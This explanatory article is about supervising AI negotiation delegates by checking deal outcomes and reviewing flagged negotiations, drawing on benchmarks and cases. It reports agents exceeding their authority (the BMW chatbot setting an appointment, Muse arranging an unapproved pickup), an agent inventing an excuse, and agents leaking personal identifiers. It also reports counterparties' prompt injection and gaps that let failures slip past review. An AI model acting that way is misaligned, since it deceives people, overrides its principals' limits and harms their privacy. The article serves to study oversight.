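# Outcome-triggered process review for AI negotiation delegates

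## Judging a negotiating agent by its results, its conduct, or both

Outcome-triggered process review is a way of supervising AI agents that negotiate or buy on someone else's behalf. The person or company in charge checks the result of every deal, which takes little effort, and closely audits the agent's behavior only when a result looks poor or odd. The method exists because agents can now make more deals than anyone has time to read, and the terms of a deal often don't show whether the agent did its job properly.

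A dispute at a Toronto car dealership in June 2026 had both features. Zack Giacomelli's 2021 BMW X3 was at BMW Toronto for repair, and he asked whether the dealer would buy it back. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. Giacomelli countered with C$28,500. Quinn called that reasonable, said the team would consider it and proposed a meeting that afternoon. Then a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer, saying that Quinn was a chatbot that had made a mistake and that the dealer would pay about C$20,000.

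The gap of more than $7,000 alerted the dealer's staff that something had gone wrong, but it did not show what. The dealer first blamed the chatbot, Quinn. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that the sales manager later blamed a human employee's miscommunication, which had led the software to mistake the customer's loan balance for the dealer's buying price. The same wrong price could result from a chatbot inventing it or passing on someone else's error, but the two faults need different repairs. The messages also show a second problem. By the manager's account, the dealer had set Quinn up only to relay offers that people had made, yet Quinn encouraged a higher counteroffer and set an appointment. The dealership probably would not have reviewed the messages if the price had been right.

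The dealer reinstated its offer after CBC News contacted it, and Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* reports that only human employees will present buy-back offers in future. The dealer may have had little legal choice. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada to a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Anyone who uses software to negotiate may be bound by the resulting deal, so reviewing a deal afterwards mostly serves to correct later ones.

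### How far delegation has gone

The principal is the person or organisation that wants the deal (here, the dealer), and the delegate is the AI agent that negotiates for the principal.

Companies first used AI delegates to negotiate with their smaller suppliers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, whose figures date from 2023, major suppliers are typically a fifth of a company's suppliers but account for four fifths of its procurement budget, so buyers had negotiated with them and offered everyone else standard terms. A chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once, and Walmart's saved an average of 7 to 10% on contracts with smaller suppliers. Those early tools had deterministic outcomes, which ruled out surprises. Newer delegates run on large language models and don't offer that assurance. In tests reported in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang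 and Xu, 2026), the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in about a fifth of negotiations.

The authority of these systems is easy to overstate. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms. But MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that a human expert at Maersk approves the final agreement and that Vodafone's system is only semi-autonomous. In a survey of American firms for Deloitte's *Agentic commerce*, nearly 40% of business buyers already used AI agents in purchasing, but the listed tasks were evaluating products, configuring orders, reviewing contracts and benchmarking prices, not negotiating. The consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 technology and procurement leaders in 2026 and found that a clear majority of companies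 keep a human in control. Among respondents, 71% named trust in autonomous decisions as a barrier to going further, and 48% named the difficulty of auditing those decisions.

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a mass-market delegate that Constantin (2026) describes in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* as an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user. That week, Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

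The clearest example of full delegation, in which nobody approves the agents' decisions, is *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Agents built on its Claude models traded the personal belongings of 69 employees. The agents wrote the listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

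### Outcome and process in one small sale

The outcome of a negotiation is the terms of the deal, or the absence of one. The process is what the delegate checked, offered, disclosed, conceded and asked permission for along the way. A process failure is conduct below the standard the delegate owes its principal, whatever the outcome.

One of the items in Project Deal was a broken folding bike. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with different models behind the agents, and the same seller's bike went to the same buyer for $65 when a stronger model did the selling and for $38 when a weaker one did. How good either price was depends on each side's reservation price, the worst price it would accept rather than walk away. Suppose the seller would have taken $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. Any price in that $50 range would have left both better off than no sale. The seller's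 surplus share is the part of the range that the seller captured:

surplus share = (price − seller's reservation price) ÷ (buyer's reservation price − seller's reservation price)

At $65 the seller's share is 35/50, or 0.70. At $38 it is 8/50, or 0.16. The buyer gets the remainder, 0.30 or 0.84.

If the same seller had faced a buyer who would pay no more than $40, the range would have been only $10, and a sale at $38 would have given the seller a share of 0.80. The seller could have gained at most $2 more, however skilled. Sellers know their own limit but seldom the buyer's, so they usually can't tell from a $38 sale whether the negotiation was weak or very good. Liang and Xu found that the division of surplus also varied with the model on the other side and with whether the delegate was buying or selling.

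An evaluation of results should also include failed negotiations. Walking away is the right outcome when the most a buyer would pay is below the least a seller would take, but otherwise it loses a deal that both sides would have accepted. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents in that tournament sometimes won strong terms but were also more likely to end in deadlock. A principal who looked only at closed deals would overrate those agents.

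### Three regimes

The easiest way to supervise a delegate is to judge every result and nothing else. A computer can do this with very little computation by comparing each price with a benchmark, such as the principal's own limit or what similar goods have sold for. People's impressions of a deal are a poor substitute for a benchmark. Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as the balanced midpoint. Deals by the stronger model averaged 4.05 and deals by the weaker one averaged 4.06, although the weaker one got worse prices.

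Even with a good measure of results, a principal who judges by results alone will blame some delegates for a stubborn counterparty and credit others for a desperate one. Some misconduct also doesn't affect the price, so a check on the asking price would miss it. In late September 2026, for example, Muse arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard from a Toronto seller's building without the seller's knowledge, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). The seller, Matt Robb, had left on a setting that allowed automatic replies, but he expected to approve any visit. He was out, and the buyer left without the keyboard after waiting about 20 minutes.

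Reviewing every negotiation would catch that case. A full record lets a reviewer see whether the delegate checked the market, gave away the principal's limit, made concessions for nothing in return or went beyond its authority. But if one record takes 20 minutes to review, the 2,000 negotiations that a chatbot can run at once take about 670 hours, or four months of one person's working time. Companies automated small contracts because they were not worth a buyer's time, and the cost of reviewing them all could easily use up the savings from automation. Software can do much of the reading, but a review can also involve questioning people. In the Toronto dealer's case, the cause lay in what an employee had communicated to the system, and somebody had to ask to find that out.

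A delegate can behave acceptably at every step and still be a weak negotiator, and comparing deals reveals this much more readily than reading any single transcript. In one run of Project Deal, the weaker model listed a lab-grown ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. A reviewer with only that conversation would see an ordinary haggle. In another run, the stronger model asked $60 for the same stone, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A reviewer would need that second result to suspect that the first asking price was too low.

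Outcome-triggered process review uses both results and conduct. The principal checks every outcome, and certain outcomes or events, called triggers, prompt a process review, which is an audit of the negotiation record to judge the delegate's conduct. A bad price can trigger a review, but only the review can establish whether there was a process failure. If checking one outcome takes time *c*, reviewing one record takes time *r*, and triggers flag *F* of *N* deals, the total time is *Nc* + *Fr*. Flagging 5% of the 2,000 negotiations cuts the reviewer's time from 670 hours to about 33.

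Outcome-triggered review saves time, but reviewers miss process failures that end in unremarkable deals and spend some of the 33 hours on delegates that merely faced a hard bargainer. This kind of review also doesn't stop a bad deal before it becomes binding. Human approval of the kind Maersk uses can, though an approver who looks only at the final terms is still judging by results, only at an earlier stage.

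Two fields already work this way. Hospital reviewers search patient records for warning signs, such as a dose of an antidote, and then read the flagged charts to judge whether treatment did harm. In financial markets, surveillance software flags unusual orders and trades, and analysts investigate whether anyone broke the rules.

### Counting the errors

The hybrid's value depends on how well its triggers select deals for review. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone has established the truth about each of 100 deals.

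| | Process failure | No process failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 6 | 9 (false alarms) | 15 |
| **Not flagged** | 4 (missed failures) | 81 | 85 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A false alarm is a flagged deal in which the review finds no process failure, and a missed failure is a deal with a process failure that no trigger flagged. Three rates follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all deals that contain a process failure: 10 of 100, or 10%.
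- Sensitivity is the share of all process failures that the triggers flag: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged deals that contain a process failure: 6 of 15, or 40%.

Reviewing the 15 deals that these triggers flag finds six failures, a positive predictive value of 40%. Reviewing 15 deals picked at random would find 1.5 on average. Although most triggered reviews find nothing, each hour of review therefore finds four times as many failures as it would with random selection.

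Positive predictive value also depends on the delegate. Suppose an upgrade halves the base rate of failure to 5%, while the triggers still flag 60% of failures and 10% of sound deals. The triggers now flag 3 failures and 9.5 sound deals per hundred deals, and positive predictive value drops to 24%. Reviewers would find fewer failures per review and might conclude that the triggers had deteriorated, when the delegate had improved.

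In practice, reviewers don't have the whole table. They open the 15 flagged records and find failures in 6, which gives them the positive predictive value. The 4 missed failures are among the 85 deals nobody has read, so sensitivity stays unknown until someone examines unflagged deals. A regime can therefore look efficient because most flagged records contain failures, even if it misses most failures overall.

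### The order of decisions

A designer should first find out whether poor results go with poor conduct in the kind of deal at hand. If they don't, triggers do no better than chance, and the money is better spent on reviewing a random sample. If they do, the designer should decide whether to review bad results, suspiciously good ones, or some of each along with a random draw. The next step is to choose the specific triggers, and then the thresholds for how bad a result must be to raise a flag. Thresholds depend on how many reviews the principal can pay for and how many false alarms each trigger produces, and they need adjusting as markets and models change. The designer also has to settle what a reviewer will examine and what standard of conduct applies, preferably before the first bad deal, since a reviewer who already knows that the price was terrible may find fault with almost anything.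 Finally, the designer needs a way to search the unflagged deals for failures that the triggers cannot catch and for delegates that have adapted to the triggers.

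## How often a poor deal signals poor conduct

Outcome-triggered review saves effort only if process failures are more common among flagged deals than among deals in general. How much more common they are depends on the flag rate, the share of all deals that the triggers flag:

positive predictive value = base rate × sensitivity ÷ flag rate

In the earlier example of 100 deals, triggered review beats random review by a factor of four, which is sensitivity divided by the flag rate (60 ÷ 15). The factor drops to 1 if the triggers flag sound deals at the same rate as deals with failures, and it can't rise much above 1 if they flag nearly everything.

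A company that reads only flagged deals can't work out this factor, but researchers can in a simulation. If they set both sides' limits and keep the full record, they can score the result and the conduct of every negotiation, as some did in 2026.

### Two scores for every negotiation

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* gives an AI agent one of two jobs. In the marketplace task, the agent buys a single product for its user. The buyer has a private maximum price, the seller has a lower private minimum, and the seller's first offer is always above the buyer's maximum. In the calendar task, the agent answers another agent's request for a meeting. It knows how much its user likes each time slot, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other agent's preferences are the reverse. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the other agent's first request always clashes with the user's plans. A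 negotiation lasts at most ten rounds.

Each negotiation gets two scores. Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that the agent secured for its user, which for a purchase equals the surplus share. Due diligence measures conduct by comparing each of the agent's decisions with what a "reasonable agent" would have done in the same situation. Microsoft wrote fixed rules for this reasonable agent, which gathers relevant information before acting, opens with a position that favors its user, and concedes only after exhausting better options. An agent that matched it on six decisions out of eight would score 0.75.

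Splitting both scores at 0.5 produces four cells:

| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome 0.5 or above** | Lucky | Robust |
| **Outcome below 0.5** | Negligent | Ineffective |

A trigger for poor outcomes selects the deals in the bottom row for review. If diligence is the standard of conduct, the trigger should catch negligent deals, but it also flags ineffective deals, which are false alarms because the delegate was diligent, and misses lucky deals, in which careless conduct still led to a good outcome.

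The four tested models completed almost every task, always against the same counterparty model, Gemini 3 Flash. Their most common cells differed sharply between the two jobs:

| Model | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63% robust | 95% negligent |
| GPT-5.4 | over 50% robust | about 90% ineffective |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | over 50% robust | about 90% ineffective |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% robust | about 90% ineffective |

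### When nearly every deal is poor

In the marketplace, prices clustered at or near the most the buyer would pay. A trigger that flags outcomes below 0.5 would therefore flag roughly 90% or more of any model's purchases. At least 95% of the flagged purchases would be negligent with GPT-4.1, compared with no more than about 10% with each of the other three models. Someone looking only at prices could not tell these situations apart.

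A company that ran all four models in equal numbers would flag over 91% of purchases. Even if the trigger caught every process failure, a triggered review would be at most 1.1 times as likely to find one as a review of a randomly chosen purchase. A trigger that compares each deal with what is usual for its kind would flag few purchases, because prices near the buyer's maximum were usual, and it would miss GPT-4.1's negligence.

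When prices are already this poor for the user, manipulation can't make them much worse, so it is hard to detect from the price. Microsoft also tested agents against counterparties that applied pressure, probed for private information or tried odd, improvised tricks. In the calendar task, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash got substantially worse meeting times when they engaged with these counterparties. In the marketplace, agents that engaged did about as badly as they had against ordinary sellers.

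Some of the ineffective deals may not be false alarms. An agent can depart from the reasonable agent's choices at almost half of its decision points and still count as diligent, and one premature concession can give away most of the surplus. In one calendar negotiation, GPT-4.1 opened with its user's favorite slot and then gave in early. A strict reviewer might call that a process failure whatever the average score. Microsoft treats poor results after a good process as a gap in capability rather than negligence, which affects the choice of remedy. But better instructions don't necessarily fix negligence. Telling agents to consult every source and press for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, while GPT-4.1, the negligent agent, barely responded.

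Outcome triggers look better on the calendar results. A trigger at 0.5 would flag at most 10% of Gemini 3 Flash's meetings and 37% of GPT-4.1's, so it would at least be selective. The share flagged is sensitive to the exact cut-off, though. Calendar agents settled below the midpoint on average even though most of their results counted as good, which suggests that many of the good results were only just good enough.

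No threshold for poor outcomes catches a careless delegate that gets a good deal by luck. GPT-4.1, for instance, once got its user a reasonable meeting time without proposing the slot the user liked best. The benchmark probably understates how common such luck would be in practice. Its counterparties always open with an unacceptable offer, so an agent that accepts the first offer always gets a bad result. Real sellers sometimes open with a fair price, and a careless delegate that accepts it looks competent. In an earlier marketplace simulation by Microsoft, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time.

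### Deals worse than the principal's limit

Some process failures do show reliably in the terms, most clearly when a delegate agrees to something its principal would rather have refused. In the supply-chain experiments by Liang and Xu, a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30 to make, so a seller that accepted 1,400 for 50 units would lose 100. Both agents had instructions to reject any contract that lost them money. The weakest models broke this instruction in about a fifth of negotiations, mid-tier models in 0.6%, and flagship models in none.

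A loss-making contract is almost certain evidence of a process failure, because accepting it breaks a direct instruction. It is also easy to detect, since a principal can calculate its own profit without knowing anything about the other side. Liang and Xu therefore recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models. They also cite a 2025 warning by Zhu and colleagues about anomalous behavior and losses when agents trade in consumer markets.

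A check against the limit only works if it uses the current limit. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents in 252 situations, such as refund disputes, medical bills and second-hand sales, each under seven different tactics by the other side. A simulated principal states one amount that the agent may accept on its own and a lower amount that it must never go below. For anything in between, the agent has to ask. In 30% of the situations, the principal raises the minimum partway through. Of the agreements that agents reached after such a change, 15% were below the new minimum. Most of these (13% of all agreements after a change) still met the old minimum, so a trigger that used the original instructions would have missed them.

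### Disclosing the limit

A delegate can respect its principal's limit and still tell the other side what it is. Liu found that this was much more common than breaking the limit. Sixteen of the 17 open-weight models in the test (models that anyone can download and run) disclosed the limit more often than they agreed to something worse. A few of them show the range, with all figures as percentages of negotiations:

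| Model | Reached a deal | Deal worse than the limit | Disclosed the limit | Acted without required approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 82 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74 | 5 | 33 | 4 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 70 | 1 | 48 | 2 |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 44 | 3 | 80 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 35 | 26 | 2 | 9 |

Granite almost never went below its principal's minimum but revealed it in nearly half of its negotiations.

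Whether disclosing a client's limit affects the price depends on how the other side uses that information. Liu's counterparty follows fixed rules, and once it learns the limit, it always offers exactly that amount and won't improve on it. In one negotiation over an internet bill, the company offered a credit of $140. The agent, running on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, replied that its client would take $165 now but would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. They settled at $145.

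The fixed rules make it possible to measure how much a disclosure reduces an agent's surplus. Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that shares useful evidence, keeps secrets, escalates when the other side claims to have made its final offer, and asks for approval when required. It captured 0.70 of the surplus a faithful agent could have obtained. When it followed the same strategy but added one sentence stating its limit, it captured none of the surplus in any deal. Adding that sentence reduced the surplus captured by two language models by about 0.3 of the attainable amount. This comparison includes only cases where the models reached a deal both with and without the sentence and did not otherwise reveal their limit.

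Across the benchmark's 17 models, 48% of 13,755 agreements involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Of those roughly 6,600 agreements, 29% left the principal better off than its limit. A trigger for deals at or below the limit would have caught the other 71%, a respectable sensitivity. The number of false alarms would depend on how often faithful negotiations also end exactly at the limit, as some will when the other side can concede nothing more.

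That 71% depends on having a ruthless counterparty, and current AI models often aren't ruthless. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. Both agents submitted an offer in each round, and once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials, one agent knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and the range containing its opponent's. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus.

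With all five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the side that knew less captured more of the surplus. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, buyers captured 58 to 70%. When only the buyer knew it, sellers captured 62 to 68%. Not knowing the other side's limit seems to have made agents bolder. For example, a seller's minimum for rice could be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10. If the seller needed $1.80, an uninformed buyer might still open near $1.20, whereas an informed buyer would know that was too low. Uninformed agents opened beyond their opponent's true limit in about two thirds of trials. Informed agents opened more gently and conceded more than they did when both sides had full information.

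If counterparties behave like this, a delegate could reveal its principal's limit and still get a better-than-average price. The evidence is indirect, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues put the limit in the informed agent's instructions. An agent that heard the same number from its opponent might doubt it. The same model also played both sides of every negotiation, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when different models negotiate with each other.

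Disclosing a limit may still be harmful despite this evidence. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. As a buyer that knew the seller's limit, the trained model lowered the price by about 45% of the range between the two limits, compared with the untrained version. A version trained as a seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit. A delegate's habit of disclosing its limit could therefore have no effect on prices for months, then become expensive when a supplier switches to an agent that bargains harder. The price change would reveal the problem only after the habit had started to cost money.

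### Failures that leave the price alone

A delegate can fail to ask permission without affecting the terms of the deal. Suppose a bicycle's owner lets a delegate accept $100 or more by itself, requires it to ask about anything from $80 to $100, and forbids it to go lower. A sale at $90 breaches the delegate's authority if the owner didn't approve it, but the price is the same as in an approved sale. In Liu's test, models made agreements or shared protected documents without the required approval in 2 to 23% of negotiations.

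Leaks of personal information also cause harm outside the negotiation, and Liu's counterparty makes no better or worse offer because of them. When a counterparty asked for the last four digits of a client's Social Security number "for security", an agent running on Gemma-4-31B gave them. A different Gemma model gave a passport number and a home address in response to a message posing as an automated compliance check. Models revealed sensitive facts in 3 to 33% of negotiations.

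Prompt injection, in which the counterparty puts fake instructions in its messages, was the most effective form of pressure on average. It raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative counterparty that made concessions on the same schedule. Trying to extract private facts under a pretext raised the share by 4 points, while false deadlines and invented legal caps made little difference. A counterparty that wants information more than money can therefore offer ordinary terms.

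A delegate can also lie and still get a good result. During Anthropic's Project Deal, one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. The agent that took up the offer for a colleague apologized for a slow reply and invented the excuse that life had been busy with a move to a new place. The outing went ahead and everyone seems to have enjoyed it, so neither the terms nor the participants' satisfaction would have prompted anyone to check.

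Lack of effort is a harder case because it affects the price in a way the principal can't easily see. When companies and other institutions in Liu's test claimed that an offer was final and nobody more senior could help, the agents tried to escalate in only 56% of cases, although escalation was always possible. The resulting deals could be well within the principal's limit and still be poor. The best language model captured 0.32 of the attainable surplus, less than half the rule-based agent's share. A principal who compared that model only with its own past deals would see nothing unusual.

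### Poor deals with other causes

Some poor results come from the principal's own choices. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value a deal would lose, for itself and for its opponent, with each further round of bargaining. The experimental conditions explained part of the variation in how the two sides divided the surplus, and these settings accounted for 90% of that part. A company that sets up its delegate to be impatient may get worse terms as a result, and a reviewer who reads the transcript will find that the agent followed its instructions.

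The effects of counterparty and role could be large too. Google's flagship model took 67% of the surplus when it bought from other companies' flagship models but 48% when it sold to them. Alibaba's took only 27% as a seller, despite being highly capable by other measures. Anyone who expected an even split might mistake a typical sale by that model for a process failure. Replacing the model would make more sense than reviewing each of its sales.

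In *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, Anthropic concluded that a book-trading market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, rather than because they traded badly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and agents then traded the books for them. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who ended up with a dull book would have had good reason to complain, but an audit of the bargaining would have found little wrong. Whether the short interview counts as the delegate's failure depends on whose job it was to ask more questions.

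### What principals notice

Complaints may be an unreliable trigger, although they cost nothing to collect and might pick up problems that a price check can't. The near-identical fairness ratings in Project Deal suggest that people don't notice worse prices. Anthropic estimated that the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker one and bought it for $2.45 less, which are substantial differences in a market where the median price was $12. Users of the stronger model were only slightly more satisfied with their deals, a difference well within what chance would produce.

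Before answering the survey, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs of the market, an advantage ordinary customers lack. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one mixed run and the stronger model in the other, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 the weaker model's. A split that uneven would often arise by chance if people had no preference.

A principal who waited for complaints would probably have received about as many about the stronger model as about the weaker one. The pilot was small, and its participants were employees who had volunteered to trade inexpensive belongings. People may examine a deal for a car or a supply contract more closely. The result also concerns weak bargaining rather than misconduct. But if people don't notice paying too much, they are even less likely to notice that their agent revealed their price limit.

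Complaints are better at revealing purchases that don't suit the buyer. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, a problem he would have spotted immediately even if the price had been excellent. Complaints and price checks are therefore likely to reveal different failures, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence that prices were good.

### Which failures remain as delegates improve

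Better models seem to avoid the failures that show up most clearly in the terms. Loss-making contracts had already disappeared among the flagship models that Liang and Xu tested. Liu's results allow a rough comparison of two other models. The smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, breached some duty in about 96% of its deals, and a trigger for terms worse than the limit would have caught around three quarters of those deals. The most faithful, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, breached a duty in only 18% of its deals, but the same trigger would have caught roughly one in fifteen of those deals. Most of its failures were unauthorized steps and leaks.

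These are two models out of 17, and size alone doesn't explain the difference. In the two model families Liu compared, no measure of conduct changed significantly with size. Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B was among the least faithful models overall, but it rarely went below the limit.

The exact rates will not carry over to a company's own delegate. The tested models were fairly small or have since been overtaken by newer ones, and Liu turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models where it was optional. The scenarios were artificial, in English, and limited to a single encounter between strangers. A real buyer may reasonably accept a worse price to keep a good supplier, but that deal would score as a poor outcome. Real principals also rarely know the other side's limit, so their measure of a poor deal will be noisier than the researchers' and probably less closely related to conduct.

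Price triggers will probably work best at catching gross errors by weak delegates. If a delegate reliably stays within its price limits, a price trigger may stop firing while the delegate continues to exceed its authority and breach confidentiality.

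## Whether to investigate bad deals, suspiciously good deals or a random sample

A principal that can review 100 of its 2,000 deals could take the 100 worst, include some of the best, or draw 100 at random. The choice depends on whether the principal wants the reviews to find bad conduct or to discourage it.

Transport companies face the same question when they check tickets. According to *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of fare inspections, uniformed inspectors should deter fare dodging because passengers see them and expect a check, but fare dodgers can also see and avoid them. Earlier research had suggested that inspectors in plain clothes catch more fare dodgers. A company that judged its inspectors only by the number of people they caught would put them all in plain clothes, even if more passengers then stopped paying.

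Economists have mostly studied audits as a way to influence conduct. In their models, a principal hires an agent, such as an employee, whose pay depends partly on what an audit finds. An AI delegate is not paid, so only some of their results apply to it. The argument for using audits to detect bad conduct is simpler and does not depend on the agent being paid.

### Why worse results are more suspicious

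Give every outcome a score *x*, with higher scores better for the principal. Let *f*ₛ(*x*) be the likelihood of that score when the delegate behaves soundly, *f*ₚ(*x*) its likelihood when there is a process failure, and *b* the base rate of failures. By Bayes' rule,

probability of a failure given *x* = 1 ÷ [1 + *L*(*x*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*], where *L*(*x*) = *f*ₛ(*x*)/*f*ₚ(*x*)

The likelihood ratio, *L*, is how many times more likely the score is under sound conduct than under a failure. Only *L* depends on the score in the formula, so if *L* rises steadily as outcomes improve, the probability of a failure must fall steadily. Economists call this steady rise in *L* the monotone likelihood ratio property.

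For example, suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for sound conduct and 0 for failures. Then *L*(*x*) = e^(*x* − 0.5). With a base rate of 10%, a score of −2 raises the probability of a failure to 58%, a score of 0.5 leaves it at 10%, and a score of 2 lowers it to about 2%. A principal with a fixed number of reviews should start with the worst deal and work upward, because reviewing a better deal in place of a worse one would lower its chance of finding a failure.

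The property doesn't hold for every duty. A missing approval doesn't change the price, so *L* equals 1 at every price and the formula returns the base rate. For disclosure of the principal's limit, *L* could fall as prices improve if counterparties bargain more gently once they learn the limit, as the informed agents did in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study.

### Auditing bad results to improve incentives

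In the standard economic model of auditing, the principal can't see how hard the agent works. The principal observes the outcome for free and can pay a fixed cost for an audit, which gives a second, imperfect signal of effort. Before work starts, the principal commits to a rule for when to audit and to a level of pay for each combination of outcome and audit finding. Pay is set so that the agent prefers to make the required effort, so the agent never shirks and the audit only ties pay more closely to effort.

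Holmstrom (1979) showed that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off, so the principal should audit everything if audits cost nothing. When audits do have a cost, the principal has to choose which outcomes to follow up.

Baiman and Demski (1980), in *Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, identified a range of situations in which the best policy is to audit only the bad outcomes or only the good ones. In a companion paper on cost overruns and other departures from budget, Baiman and Demski (1980) found that investigating selected cases can motivate an agent, but that the best policy is far more subtle than in an analysis with a single decision-maker. An accountant can decide whether to check a machine for faults from the probabilities alone, but an employee's behavior depends on the investigation policy.

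Lower-tailed review, which means investigating only bad outcomes, was the better policy in much of the later work. *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* (Dye, 1986) allowed the principal to audit at random, and still found in a variety of settings that the principal should investigate if and only if output falls below a critical level. An audit after a bad outcome lets the principal spare people who worked hard but were unlucky, so low pay falls more heavily on those who did not work hard.

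Dye's principal either audits or doesn't, while the principal in *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard* (1992) chooses how much to spend on each investigation. If extra spending brings diminishing returns, the best amount falls gradually as the outcome improves, in a variety of settings. For an AI delegate, this could mean that software reads the record of a slightly disappointing deal and a person also examines a very bad one. The depth of a review can also depend on what the reviewer finds. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes studied a principal who pays for signals of effort one at a time. Under certain conditions, the principal should stop once the accumulated evidence crosses either of two thresholds.

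*Managerial Hedging and Portfolio Monitoring* (Bisin, Gottardi and Rampini, 2008) also supports investigating bad results, but for a different reason. Shareholders tie a manager's pay to the firm's results, and the manager may secretly buy financial contracts that pay out when the firm does badly, which weakens the incentive to work. Shareholders who discover these contracts can seize the payout but can't impose a further penalty. They should therefore inspect the manager's portfolio only when the firm has done badly, because only then would there be a payout to seize. By the same reasoning, an auditor would investigate the results that make a particular kind of misconduct profitable, which are not necessarily the worst ones.

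### Auditing good results

An audit makes pay less predictable, and a risk-averse agent needs compensation for that. The amount depends on whether the agent bears the extra risk in good times or bad. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné (2002), in *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis*, worked out when this reverses the usual advice.

Let *u* be the utility the agent gets from pay and *u*′ the extra utility from one more dollar. For any given outcome, the principal should set pay so that 1/*u*′ has the same average value with an audit as without one. Three utility functions show what follows:

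- If utility is the logarithm of pay, 1/*u*′ equals pay itself. The agent gets the same average pay either way, but less certain pay after an audit, and so dislikes audits. The principal should audit bad results.
- If utility is the square root of pay, 1/*u*′ is twice the utility. Average utility is the same with and without an audit, so the agent is indifferent, and only the number of audits matters.
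- If utility is pay to the power of two thirds, it is proportional to the square of 1/*u*′. Squaring rewards variation, so the agent gains from audits on average. The principal should audit good results.

Whether the principal should audit good or bad results generally depends on two measures of the agent's preferences. Absolute risk aversion, −*u*″/*u*′, measures how much the agent dislikes risk. Absolute prudence, −*u*‴/*u*″, measures how strongly the agent prefers to face an extra risk when things are otherwise going well. The principal should audit good results if prudence is more than three times risk aversion, and bad results if it is less. For the same number of audits, a random sample that ignores the outcome always ranks between the two. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné (2007), in *Ranking Contingent Monitoring Systems*, describe the choice as a balance between incentives and downside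 risk.

The condition for auditing good results is hard to meet. Log utility and constant absolute risk aversion, both common assumptions in economics, fail it. Under constant absolute risk aversion, prudence equals risk aversion.

The square-root case also gives a formula for how many outcomes to audit. Let *K* be the cost of an audit, and let *I*ₓ and *I*ᵧ measure how informative the outcome and the audit are about effort. (For a normally distributed signal whose average rises one for one with effort, this measure is 1 divided by the variance.) At intermediate costs, the best share to audit is

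[√(*I*ᵧ/*K*) − *I*ₓ] ÷ *I*ᵧ

With *I*ₓ = 1, *I*ᵧ = 3 and *K* = 0.75, the principal should audit a third of outcomes. If a better benchmark raised *I*ₓ to 1.5, the share would drop to a sixth.

A second argument for auditing good results is that strong rewards for a measurable task can lead people to neglect duties that the outcome doesn't measure. *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 1999) cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson's account of American police departments that emphasized rapid response and record keeping. Officers concentrated on crime reports and easy arrests, which produced statistics, at the expense of keeping order. The usual remedy is to weaken the rewards. The paper instead proposes keeping them strong and auditing the less visible task only after high performance on the visible one.

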